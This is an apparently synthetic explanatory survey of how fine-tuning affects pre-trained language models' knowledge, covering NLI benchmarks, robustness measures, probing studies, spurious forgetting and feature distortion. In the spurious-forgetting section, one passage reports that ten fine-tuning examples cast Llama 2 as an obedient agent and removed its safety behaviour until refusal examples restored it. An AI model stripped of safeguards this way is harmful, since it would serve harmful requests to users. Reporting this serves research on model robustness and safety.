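# Does fine-tuning preserve a pre-trained language model's understanding of language, and why can small changes in wording break it?

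## Pre-training, fine-tuning and how understanding is tested

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the words of a text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers it uses to process an input. Developers usually set these weights in two stages. In pre-training, the network predicts missing or next words in large amounts of general text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. In fine-tuning, developers train the same network further on examples of one task, such as sorting reviews into favourable and unfavourable, and usually let all the weights change.

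Fine-tuned models do very well on standard test sets, but a typo or synonym that a reader would hardly notice sometimes makes a correct answer wrong. Fine-tuning may damage what the network gained in pre-training, or it may leave that knowledge intact but produce answers that don't depend on it. To tell which, one has to know what happens to a sentence inside the network.

### One sentence pair, from text to weight update

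Much of the research uses natural language inference (NLI). The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and outputs one of three labels: entailment (the hypothesis follows from the premise), contradiction, or neutral. A standard collection of such pairs is MNLI, which Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, presented. One of its premises is "I am a lacto-vegetarian." The hypothesis is "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy." The right label is neutral, since a lacto-vegetarian eats dairy but may not care much for cheese. (One of the people who checked this pair chose entailment, so the line can be fine.)

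In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pre-trained Google's network of the same name on 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the tokens at random, blanked out most of those, and trained the network to recover the originals from the words on both sides. They also trained it to predict whether one passage really followed another. Neither task requires hand-labelled data. A network can better fill the gap in "the keys to the cabinet ___ on the table" if its features encode that the verb goes with "keys", which is why people expect pre-training to yield some grammar and word meaning.

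The NLI pair then goes through these steps:

1. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. "Cheese" stays whole and "lacto-vegetarian" breaks into several pieces. A special classification token goes in front, and a separator marks where the premise ends.
2. Each token becomes a vector, the sum of three learned vectors for its identity, its position and the sentence it belongs to. Twelve layers, in the smaller version of BERT, recompute these vectors in turn. The results are the network's features, 768 numbers per token. The final vector at the classification token, C, stands for the whole pair.
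3. The task head turns C into label scores. It is a new matrix W with one row per label, so 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights on top of the 110 million that came from pre-training. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total.
4. In training, the algorithm compares the probabilities with the right label and updates the weights.

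If the scores are 2 for entailment, 1 for neutral and 0 for contradiction, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model therefore outputs entailment, but the correct label is neutral. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label, about 1.41 in this case; it would be 0 if neutral had probability 1. For every weight, the algorithm computes which direction of change would lower the loss and moves the weight a small step in that direction. Each update changes both the pre-trained layers and W, which starts out random. The cheese pair belongs to a portion of MNLI that researchers hold back for evaluation, but the same steps apply to training pairs. Devlin and colleagues used 32 pairs per update and went through the training data three times. With MNLI's 392,702 training pairs, that makes roughly 37,000 updates.

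Two common alternatives are head-only training and prompting. Head-only training updates W and keeps the pre-trained weights fixed, so each sentence's features stay the same as they were after pre-training. A prompted model isn't trained on the task's examples. The user writes the task as an instruction, and the answer is either the text the model generates or the permitted answer word to which it gives the highest probability.

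### Recurrent networks and transformers

A recurrent network reads a sentence word by word and keeps a single vector as its state. At each step it computes a new state from the old one and the current word, so anything the answer needs from the start of the sentence has to be preserved through every later step. The best-known kind, the LSTM (long short-term memory), helps preserve this information with gates, which are learned multipliers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old state carries forward. Williams and colleagues ran an LSTM over each MNLI sentence in both directions, averaged its states, and got about 67% of the test pairs right.

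BERT is a transformer, a network that uses attention instead of a running state. In every layer, attention builds a new vector for each token from a weighted sum over the tokens available to it, with weights computed separately for each token. The vector for "dairy" in the hypothesis can therefore draw directly on "lacto-vegetarian" in the premise, however many words separate them.

Transformers differ in which tokens each token can attend to. In an encoder such as BERT, every token attends to the words on both sides. In a decoder, such as the GPT models, a token attends only to what came before it, which suits predicting the next word. "Large language model" now mostly means a decoder, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) describes pairs of encoders and decoders trained on the same data with the same recipe. On MNLI, an encoder with 400 million weights beat a decoder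 with a billion, even when the decoder had received extra training of the kind used for encoders. Work on fine-tuned encoders is therefore still relevant to systems in use.

### What researchers mean by understanding

In this literature, "understanding" means only that the model's answers follow the meaning of the text. The answers should stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, and they should change when the meaning changes in a way that matters for the task.

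Researchers have paid more attention to the requirement that a model's answer stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, call this consistency, and Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Accurate, yet inconsistent?*, argue that a model that really understood language would have to be consistent. But consistency alone is a weak requirement. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to judge whether two sentences mean the same, and it was perfectly consistent only because it labelled every pair "equivalent", having learned nothing useful.

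A better test checks both that a model ignores harmless edits and that it responds to edits that matter. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proposed the CheckList method, which includes both kinds of test. An invariance test makes a harmless edit, such as changing "thanks" to "thakns" in a tweet to an airline, and the predicted sentiment should stay the same. A directional test makes an edit that should affect the prediction. For example, two duplicate questions about the population of England stop being duplicates if "England" is replaced with "Turkey" in one of them. BERT fine-tuned on sentiment failed 5.2% of the typo tests, while another copy fine-tuned to spot duplicate questions failed 35.1% of the tests that changed a name in only one question. The tasks differ, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but they show that ignoring an edit can be as much of a fault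 as overreacting to one. Word order gives a purer case, since "The lawyer saw the actor" and "The actor saw the lawyer" contain the same words but neither entails the other.

Some experiments go further and destroy the meaning. Deleting the nouns from the cheese pair leaves "I am a" and "I enjoy eating too much to abstain from", so a reader can only guess at the label. If a model still does well on thousands of such items, it must be using something other than the information a reader would need. A high score is therefore suspicious here, though it would be a good sign if the only change were a typo.

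### MNLI, ANLI and GLUE

To create MNLI, paid crowd workers read a premise and wrote three hypotheses: one definitely correct, one that might be correct and one definitely incorrect. The premises come from ten genres, including fiction, telephone calls and government reports. Only five genres appear in the training data, so the test can include both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text. Four more people labelled each test pair, and the majority label became the final one. Individual labels matched the final label 88.7% of the time, so a model that scores 88% or 90% agrees with the final labels about as often as individual annotators did.

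To make ANLI harder, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, asked people to write hypotheses that a strong model would get wrong. The writers saw the model's probabilities after each attempt, and other people checked the successful ones. They ran three rounds, first against BERT and then against versions of RoBERTa, a transformer of the same design pre-trained on more text. The test set has 3,200 pairs with balanced labels, so guessing gives 33%. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on data that included the ANLI training pairs, scored 53.7% on this test set and 91% on MNLI. Scores have since risen a good deal. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, got 75.2% in November 2026 from a prompted model, Qwen3.8-27B.

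*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combines nine English tasks, including MNLI, because models of the time each handled one task and struggled outside it. Other tasks include classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), deciding whether two questions or sentences mean the same thing (QQP and MRPC), and a small inference set (RTE). Training sets range from 634 to 393,000 examples, and a small one gives fine-tuning far less evidence about what the task requires. Models quickly outgrew GLUE, as Nie and colleagues noted in 2019, but researchers still often use its tasks in experiments on robustness.

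### Measuring robustness

Robustness means still giving the right answer when the text changes but its meaning doesn't. The simplest measure is the accuracy drop, which is the score on clean text minus the score on changed text, in percentage points. In *Brittlebench* (2026), typos and spacing changes lowered the accuracy of even the largest models by several points. A model's clean accuracy doesn't reliably predict the size of its drop. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared 41 prompted models on sorting user requests by intent. The model with the best clean score lost nearly nine times as much accuracy to typos as a closely related model of the same size.

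Measuring only the drop in accuracy can also hide changes that cancel out. If an edit turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same. In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) count both kinds of change as failures, reasoning that if a model gets an item right only after a rewording, it still depends on the wording. When an edit changes the correct label, they expect the model's answer to change too.

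*How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger, 2024) defines consistency as the probability that a model gets two paraphrases of the same problem both right or both wrong. If θ is the share of a problem's paraphrases that the model gets right, consistency is the average of θ² + (1 − θ)² over all problems. If a model with 80% accuracy gets every paraphrase right for 80% of problems and every paraphrase wrong for the rest, its consistency is 1, and wording explains none of its errors. If it instead gets 80% of the paraphrases of each problem right, its consistency is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, the lowest value possible at that accuracy. This minimum rises with accuracy (at 95% it is already about 0.9), so the measure works best for comparing models with similar accuracy. In the paper's tests, consistency rose sharply with pre-training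 but not with fine-tuning.

Random typos measure how well a model handles ordinary carelessness. To test the worst case, a program searches for damaging edits. It tries many small changes, such as synonyms for each word, keeps those that lower the model's probability for the right label, and stops when the answer flips or the options run out. The success rate is the share of originally correct answers that the search flips. If a model gets 90 of 100 items right and the search flips 45 of them, the success rate is 50% and accuracy under attack is 45%. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, ran two such synonym searches against BERT after ordinary fine-tuning on film reviews. Accuracy was 38.1% under one search and 40.7% under the other, below the 50% expected from random guessing between two labels.

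Retained performance, R, allows for the fact that guessing already earns something:

R = 100 × (changed score − chance) / (clean score − chance)

An R of 100 means no loss, 0 means accuracy fell to chance, and a negative value means it fell below chance. For a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on MNLI, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis report 87.8% accuracy on the unchanged text and an R of 72 after the nouns are removed. Chance is 33.3%, so the model started 54.5 points above chance and kept 72% of that, or about 39.2 points. Its accuracy on the changed text is therefore about 72.5%, a drop of 15.3 points. A model that started at 50% and lost the same 15.3 points would have an R of only about 8.

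All these measures evaluate a model's outputs. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) points out that two edits can do similar damage to a model's answers while disturbing different parts of its computation. The scores don't show which parts, so researchers also train probes, small classifiers that test what information a network's frozen features contain.

### The competing explanations

Researchers have defended five positions on what fine-tuning does to pre-trained knowledge and what the tests can show. Some of these positions are compatible, since a network might lose some knowledge and fail to use some of what remains.

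- Pre-training gives robustness that carries over. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, take this view. It implies that a fine-tuned transformer should lose less than an older kind of network when the style or topic of the text shifts.
- Fine-tuning erases the knowledge. Dong and colleagues speak of catastrophic forgetting: as the network fits a small dataset, it fails to retain general linguistic features that pre-training had captured. Probes should then find less in the network afterwards than before.
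- Fine-tuning distorts the knowledge. According to Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, whose experiments use images, features change for inputs like the training data and much less for others, and the task head ends up fitting only the changed ones. Head-only training should then do better on unfamiliar inputs.
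- The knowledge stays but the model does not use it. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, call this the Missed Connection Hypothesis: BERT picks up the syntax of a sentence, but few MNLI examples indicate that syntax matters for the label. A small number of the right examples should then repair a lot. Their rival hypothesis is that pre-training never supplied the syntax to begin with.
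- Benchmarks cannot tell. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis hold that where surface cues and real inference earn the same score, the score is no evidence for either. How much a model retains should then depend more on the dataset than on the model.

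## What pre-trained knowledge is still in the network after fine-tuning

To test whether fine-tuning erases a network's knowledge of language, researchers have trained probes on the features of fine-tuned networks and tried to restore abilities that seemed lost. Both methods usually find most of the original knowledge. Some of it is lost, though, and how much depends a good deal on the task and the part of the network examined.

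### How a probe works

One property that a probe can test for is semantic role, or who did what to whom. In "The lawyer saw the actor", the lawyer is the agent, the one who does the seeing. To find out whether BERT's features contain this information, researchers take these steps:

1. They freeze the network, so that none of its weights can change.
2. They run it on sentences that already carry role labels and save the vectors it computes for "lawyer" and "saw".
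3. They train the probe to predict "agent" from those vectors. Only the probe's own weights change.
4. They score the probe on sentences that weren't in its training data.
5. They repeat all this with a fine-tuned copy of the network and a fresh probe of the same size, then compare the two scores.

If the probe's score barely changes after fine-tuning, the information is still available. If the score falls a lot, fine-tuning has either removed the information or rearranged it so that this probe can't recover it.

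A high probe score alone is weak evidence of what a network knows, because the probe is also a trained model and can score well using only word identity. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, ran their probes on a BERT with random weights. The part-of-speech probe still reached an F1 of about 84, compared with 97.5 on the pre-trained network. (F1 is a score out of 100 that penalises both wrong labels and missed ones.) The meaningful measure is how far a network's score exceeds a baseline like this.

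### Probing BERT before and after fine-tuning

Merchant and colleagues fine-tuned BERT separately on MNLI, SQuAD and dependency parsing. In SQuAD, the model marks the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage. In dependency parsing, it links each word to the word it depends on grammatically. They then probed for eight properties. The table gives the pre-trained score for five of them and the change after fine-tuning. The last column shows how well the probe does with only the vectors from before BERT's first layer, which identify the words but not their context.

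| Property | Pre-trained BERT | After MNLI | After SQuAD | After parsing | Words without context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.53 | −0.17 | −1.52 | −0.22 | −8.99 |
| Phrase type | 84.35 | −2.18 | +0.08 | +4.35 | −24.13 |
| Semantic role | 92.87 | −0.36 | −2.90 | −0.50 | −13.57 |
| Coreference | 95.72 | −0.49 | −0.84 | −1.22 | −5.82 |
| Relation between entities | 79.50 | −0.75 | −0.37 | −2.53 | −20.68 |

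Most of the changes are about as small as the differences between repeated fine-tuning runs (±0.7). The last column allows a stricter comparison because it shows how much BERT's layers had added to word identity alone. Fine-tuning on MNLI removed between 2% and 10% of that gain, depending on the property. The largest loss, about a fifth, was in semantic roles after fine-tuning on SQuAD, which is noticeable but far from catastrophic forgetting.

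Fine-tuning on MNLI changed the model's features mainly in the top layers, and accuracy dropped only when the researchers froze the last two layers or more.

Miaschi, Brunato and colleagues (2020), in *Linguistic Profiling of a Neural Language Model*, were more pessimistic about how much knowledge survives fine-tuning. They probed for 68 properties of sentences, such as length, the share of past-tense verbs and the depth of the syntactic tree. Each probe was a linear model that predicted one property's value from the vector at the classification token. The score was a rank correlation, so 1 means the probe put the sentences in exactly the right order. Probes on pre-trained BERT averaged 0.69, compared with 0.38 for predictions from sentence length alone.

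They then fine-tuned ten copies of BERT, each to tell from one English sentence whether the writer's native language was Italian or one other language. Probe scores fell, especially in the higher layers, and they fell most where the two languages were most alike. In the Spanish-Italian task, scores for punctuation and variety of vocabulary fell by about 0.2 at the output layer, compared with 0.06 to 0.08 in the Korean-Italian task. The Spanish task was also the hardest (70% accuracy, against 86% for Korean), so learning it may have required losing more of BERT's general features. Most of these drops, including the largest, weren't statistically significant. But nearly all the scores fell, so some loss is probably real.

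The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they measured different things:

- **Where they looked.** The final vector at the classification token is exactly what the task head takes as input, so fine-tuning shapes it more directly than anything else in the network. Nothing in the native-language task rewards keeping a record of tree depth there. Merchant and colleagues used the vectors of individual words, which could keep such details after the sentence-level vector has dropped them. Even so, their probes for syntactic structure found the clearest declines in the final layer.
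- **What the fine-tuning task needed.** Training on parsing improved the phrase-type score by more than four points and slightly lowered the scores for coreference and relations.
- **How powerful the probe was.** A linear probe misses information that a small neural network could still untangle, so a mere rearrangement can look like a loss. A bigger probe has the opposite fault, since it may learn the property from its own training data. There isn't a correct size.

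Both studies may also slightly underestimate how much linguistic knowledge is lost in fine-tuning, because they probed on standard annotated corpora, which differ from the text used for fine-tuning. Merchant and colleagues found that the features of Wikipedia sentences changed much less than those of MNLI sentences, so a probe trained on MNLI-like text might have shown larger losses.

### When the new task works against the old knowledge

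Probe scores don't show how fine-tuning moves the features. In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) treated each feature vector as a point in space and grouped the points into non-overlapping clusters that each held only one label. In the smallest BERT they tested, separating the parts of speech took 3,936 clusters before fine-tuning and 20 afterwards. In the standard 110-million-weight BERT, each label already had a single cluster on four of the five tasks, and a simple classifier could already separate them. Fine-tuning still pushed those clusters further apart.

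Fine-tuning stretched the arrangement of the clusters but preserved their overall layout. Zhou and Srikumar compared the distances between all pairs of clusters before and after fine-tuning, and the correlation stayed above 0.5 even in the top layers.

Stretching can still do damage if the new task has no use for an old distinction. The "in" of "in March" expresses time and the "in" of "in Boston" expresses place, but a part-of-speech tagger has to give both the same label. Zhou and Srikumar trained a probe to identify what a preposition expresses, using differently fine-tuned copies of BERT:

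- With no fine-tuning, the probe was right 87.75% of the time.
- After fine-tuning on the same task, it was right 89.58% of the time.
- After fine-tuning on a closely related preposition task, it was right 88.53% of the time.
- After fine-tuning on part-of-speech tagging, it was right 83.24% of the time, and every one of the 40 labels had moved closer to its nearest neighbour.

This is better evidence of erasure than anything in the MNLI results, because there is a reason to expect the loss and the geometry matches it. But the loss is only 4.5 points, in a case the researchers picked because the two tasks conflict.

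Some kinds of understanding may be missing before fine-tuning starts, in which case fine-tuning can't erase them. Yu and Ettinger (2021), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Composition in Transformers*, studied composition, which is how the meanings of words combine into the meaning of a phrase. For example, "law school" and "school law" contain the same words but mean different things. Yu and Ettinger had previously found that pre-trained transformers handle such phrases poorly, so they tested whether fine-tuning would help. They fine-tuned models on two tasks that ought to require composition: judging whether two sentences with nearly the same words are paraphrases, and rating the sentiment of phrases of many lengths.

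Fine-tuning mostly didn't improve how well the models represented the meaning of phrases. Yu and Ettinger trained a probe to recognise paraphrased phrases. It scored over 90% when it could use the number of shared words as a clue, but barely above chance when every pair shared exactly half its words, both before and after fine-tuning. They also compared the similarity of phrase vectors with human ratings for 410 reversed pairs like "law school" and "school law". Fine-tuning on sentiment raised BERT's best correlation from about 0.2 to 0.39, but RoBERTa's correlations got worse after fine-tuning on either of the study's two tasks.

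Part of the explanation is that the models could do well on the paraphrase data without learning much about meaning. A classifier that received only the distance a swapped word had moved, and none of the words, got 71% right, compared with 80% for the fine-tuned BERT.

### Whether the model uses what a probe can find

All these studies share a weakness, because a probe can find information in the features that the model's answer doesn't depend on. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) makes this objection and proposes removing that information from the features, running the rest of the network as usual, and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

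For a linear probe, the removal is a short calculation. The probe's weights define a direction w in feature space, and everything the probe detects in a feature vector h lies along that direction. Subtracting that part gives

h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

If h is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), then h′ is (0, 4), so the only coordinate the probe uses is now 0. Since a property is usually encoded along several directions, the original method trains a new probe on what remains and repeats the subtraction until no probe succeeds. If the model then does worse at its task, it was relying on the property.

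If a model performs worse after a linguistic property is removed, the cause may be general damage, because removing enough directions harms a network whatever they encode. A fair test therefore needs a control that removes random directions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) ran this control in three cases. In two of them, random removal did more harm than the original method had done, so the harm from the original method is weak evidence that the model used the property. Two more precise removal methods, mean projection and LEACE, passed the same check. Models edited with them also recovered better when the researchers supplied the correct values of the missing property, which suggests that the edit had removed the property and little else.

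Activation patching replaces information instead of deleting it. Researchers copy some of the features from one sentence into the network while it processes another, and check whether the output changes accordingly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that deletion tests whether the model relies on a piece of information, while patching tests whether that information is enough to produce the behaviour.

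Merchant and colleagues, who didn't intervene in this way, suggested that linguistic features survive fine-tuning but may not always contribute to the final prediction. Their probes can't show whether the features contribute. Miaschi and colleagues found that their probes were more accurate on sentences whose writers the fine-tuned model had classified correctly. This could be because the model uses the features, or because some sentences are easier for both the probes and the model.

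Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, combined probing with intervention. They trained four small decoders from scratch on Wikipedia text, the largest with 57 million weights outside its word vectors. Each model then had to answer questions such as "Who took a walk?" by marking words in a sentence. For the largest model, they compared three versions:

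- With random layers that never had any pre-training, F1 was 26.1.
- With pre-trained layers kept frozen, it was 44.7.
- With full fine-tuning, it was 65.8.

Pre-training thus seems to supply a little under half of the total gain, and fine-tuning the layers supplies the rest. In the frozen version, however, training could still adjust the input vectors that represent each word. When Griffiths and Musolesi froze those as well, except for one separator token, the advantage over random layers shrank from 18.6 points to 3.6, and the two smallest models had no reliable advantage. So pre-training had built something useful into the layers, but most of it helped only once the input vectors had adapted to the new task. Head-only training, which doesn't change those vectors, could easily underestimate what such a network has learned.

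They also looked for neurons that respond selectively to particular roles and set them to zero. In the smaller of two GPT-2 models, removing the "agent" neurons lowered the score on agent questions by 9.4 points, while removing random neurons did almost nothing. In the larger model, removing the agent neurons lowered the score by only 0.8 points, about the size of the variation between runs. Both networks have agent-selective neurons, but only the smaller one clearly depends on them. The larger one may store the same information in several places, so this result doesn't show that it makes no use of information about the agent.

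### Reviving abilities that seemed lost

Retraining a fine-tuned model on an old ability can help show whether the model lost that ability or merely stopped using it. If the model recovers the ability much faster than a new model could learn it, some of the earlier knowledge must have survived.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, used a task simple enough that they could trace how the network does it. They pre-trained a small transformer to count letters in a string, mostly the letter a, and then fine-tuned it to count the letter b. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting the a's, as before, and adding one. Jain and colleagues use the term "wrapper" for a small step like this, added to what the model already does.

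After this fine-tuning, the model could no longer report the number of a's. When the researchers deleted 5 to 15 well-chosen neurons, it could do so again, and its new skill declined. Deleting neurons can't teach a network to count, so the old ability must have survived fine-tuning underneath the wrapper.

However, probes detected a real loss of information about the a's when pre-training had rarely covered the letter b and fine-tuning used a learning rate ten times higher, so that each update changed the weights more.

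Jain and colleagues tried the same idea on models that write short children's stories. Fine-tuning had taught the models to avoid plot twists, and the researchers then trained them to write twists again. In one version, the proportion of stories with a twist rose from 12% to 56% within 30 updates. A model whose pre-training had contained no twists also started at 12%, but reached only 31%. This comparison matters because fast learning alone would be weak evidence that the first model had kept what it learned in pre-training.

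In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) coined the term "spurious forgetting" for a drop in performance without a matching loss of knowledge. They pre-trained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and fine-tuned it to answer questions about them. Then they fine-tuned it again on 20,000 new people. Within 150 updates, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

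To see what was left, Zheng and colleagues retrained the model briefly on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. The retraining data contained no answers about the people in the test, so the model could only get those right if it still stored them. It got 96% right, even at the end of the second fine-tuning. The earlier collapse was measured on the first token of each answer and the recovery on the whole answer, which is harder, so the difference in measures doesn't exaggerate the recovery. The researchers conclude that the model answered wrongly before the retraining because it had lost its "task alignment", meaning its ability to apply what it stores to the task.

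Something similar happened in a full-sized chat model, Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. Fine-tuning on ten examples that presented the model as an obedient agent cut its score on a safety test from 100% to 0%. Fine-tuning on ten examples of refusals then raised the score back to about 99%. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) argues that such reversals are easy because task alignment mostly concerns the first few tokens of an answer.

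*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the mechanism. The researchers also used invented biographies, but split the possible answers (cities, employers and so on) into two halves. One group of people, A, had answers from the first half only. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from the second half. The model's recall of the facts about A collapsed, partly recovered while training continued on the new people alone, and then slowly declined.

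The collapse happens because all questions about hometowns look alike, so the network represents them with similar vectors. An update for one new person moves the vectors for everyone in the same direction, which raises the scores of all the answers in the second half. Suppose that for one person in A, the correct city, Boston, scores 5, Denver from the same half scores 3, and Lisbon from the second half scores 2. If the shift adds 4 to every answer in the second half, Lisbon scores 6 and the network gives it as the answer. Boston still scores higher than Denver, so the fact is still in the network, and subtracting the shift restores the correct answer.

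Palit and colleagues did this subtraction in their trained transformer by splitting the change in each old fact's scores into the average change over all old facts of the same type and a remainder specific to that fact. When they removed the average, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. The partial recovery involves normalisation, which rescales each vector to a fixed length. As the shared shift grows, normalisation shrinks the part of the vector that distinguishes one person from another. Once the model has learned the new people individually, its correct answers depend on that part, so further training reduces the shift.

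They then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a language model with a billion weights and ordinary pre-training, on new facts. From the change in each weight matrix, they removed the single direction that accounted for most of that change. This restored most of the old facts that the model had stopped recalling, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. When the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers, recall of the old facts never recovered during training, but the edit restored most of them. The edit couldn't undo the gradual decline in recall specific to each fact, which was real forgetting. These results come from one pre-trained model and cover only factual recall, so the balance between hidden and erased knowledge could be different for grammar.

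## How updating the weights distorts pre-trained features

The shift that Palit and colleagues traced moved all the old facts together, but in the feature distortion that Kumar and colleagues describe, features move more for inputs like the training data than for others. The distortion starts because the new task head has random initial weights, so its predictions are poor even if the features are excellent. Training then adjusts every weight that contributed to the error, including the ones that were already right.

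### A network with three weights

A very small network is enough to show the effect. It has two feature weights, b1 and b2, and a head with one weight, v:

prediction = v(b1·x1 + b2·x2)

Pre-training has set b1 = b2 = 1, and the right answer is always x1 + x2, so the features are perfect and the head only has to learn v = 1. The only training example is the input (1, 0) with target 1. The test input is (0, 1), also with target 1.

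Head-only training changes only v. It ends at v = 1, and the test prediction is 1, which is correct.

Now let all three weights change. The loss is (v·b1 − 1)². Since x2 is 0 in the training example, b2 doesn't appear in the loss and never moves. With infinitely small steps (gradient flow), the other two weights follow

rate of change of v = −2(v·b1 − 1)·b1

rate of change of b1 = −2(v·b1 − 1)·v

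Multiplying the first line by v and the second by b1 makes the right-hand sides equal. So v² and b1² change at the same rate, and b1² − v² stays constant. If v starts at 0, that constant is 1. Training stops when v·b1 = 1, and substituting b1 = 1/v gives 1/v² − v² = 1, so v ≈ 0.786 and b1 ≈ 1.272. The training prediction is then right, but the test prediction, v·b2 = 0.786, is too low because part of the correction went into b1, which the test input doesn't use.

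A head that starts too large causes the opposite error:

| Procedure | v | b1 | b2 | Training prediction | Test prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All weights, from v = 0 | 0.786 | 1.272 | 1 | 1 | 0.786 |
| All weights, from v = 2 | 1.817 | 0.550 | 1 | 1 | 1.817 |
| Head first, then all weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, the head reaches v = 1 before the features can be updated. The loss and both rates of change are then 0. Kumar and colleagues recommend this order and call it LP-FT, for "linear probing then fine-tuning".

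Stopping early wouldn't help. The value of v rises from 0 towards 0.786 and never reaches 1, so the test prediction is wrong throughout training.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this for networks that compute vᵀBx, where the matrix B turns an input x into k features and the vector v is the head. They assume that the right answers follow the same formula with ideal weights, and that the pre-trained B is within a distance ε of the ideal one. The training inputs vary in only some directions, while the test inputs also vary in others. Training minimises squared error by gradient flow. Then, at every moment of fine-tuning,

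√L ≥ √σ · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w‖) / (1 + ‖w‖)² − ε ]

L is the average squared error on the test inputs, and σ measures how much those inputs vary in the direction where they vary least. cos θ is positive if every pre-trained feature depends partly on directions that the training data lack. w is the ideal weights of the whole network, and φ measures how far the starting head is from the ideal one, so a worse starting head raises the lower bound on the error.

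The error in the pre-trained features, ε, is subtracted on the right-hand side, so if the features are poor, that side is negative and the theorem guarantees nothing. As the features approach perfection, the error of head-only training becomes negligible compared with that of full fine-tuning.

When the pre-trained features are imperfect, full fine-tuning has an advantage over head-only training on familiar inputs. Suppose pre-training had left b = (1, 0.5) in the small network, and the training data included both (1, 0) and (0, 1) with target 1. Head-only training does best with v = 1.2, which gives predictions of 1.2 and 0.6, while training all the weights can get both right.

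The theorem applies to networks without the nonlinear steps that real ones use, and the proof that training the head first avoids the error applies only when the features are perfect. Experiments are needed to tell whether these results matter in practice.

### Results on images

Kumar and colleagues ran theirs on ten sets of test images that differed from the training images. For one of them, a network learned to recognise objects in sketches and then had to recognise them in photographs, clip art and paintings. Full fine-tuning got 55.5% right, head-only training 79.7% and head-first training 80.7%. The averages over all the datasets show the same order on unfamiliar images:

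| Procedure | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Head first, then all weights | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Full fine-tuning beat head-only training on just two of the ten test sets, both of which closely imitate the training images. It was also more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of animal, at 71% against 66%, when the researchers started from a weaker pre-trained network. Both exceptions are consistent with the theorem, which assumes good pre-trained features and a large change in the inputs. With early stopping, full fine-tuning still averaged 61.3%, against 67.1% for head-only training, even when the researchers used the unfamiliar images to choose the stopping point and learning rate.

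The evidence that uneven movement causes the damage is weaker. In the animal dataset, the training images include black bears and the test images include polar bears. Fine-tuning moved the features by an average distance of 0.0188 for familiar animals and 0.0167 for unfamiliar ones. The linear theory predicts no movement in directions that the training data lack, but the features of unfamiliar animals moved 89% as far as those of familiar ones. Some movement is expected, since polar bears look much like black bears. But head-first training moved the features of both groups only about one-eighteenth as far, and its advantage may come simply from changing everything less.

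### Results on text

With the image networks, training only a simple head on the pre-trained features came within about two points of full fine-tuning on familiar images. Language tasks often need more than that. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, tested these procedures on RoBERTa with 13 text datasets. On RTE, the small inference set in GLUE, head-only training reached 57.7%, where guessing would get 50%, and full fine-tuning reached 74.7%. RoBERTa's frozen features may contain what the task requires, but not in a form that a linear head can use, so they aren't "good" in the theorem's sense.

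Tomihari and Sato also trained RoBERTa to classify the sentiment of 3,000 Amazon reviews and tested it on three other sources: DynaSent (deliberately difficult sentences), SemEval (tweets) and SST-5 (film reviews).

| Procedure | Amazon | DynaSent | SemEval | SST-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 83.0% | 42.7% | 50.0% | 56.8% |
| Full fine-tuning | 88.7% | 44.3% | 52.2% | 72.5% |
| Head first, then all weights | 88.9% | 45.4% | 52.0% | 73.8% |

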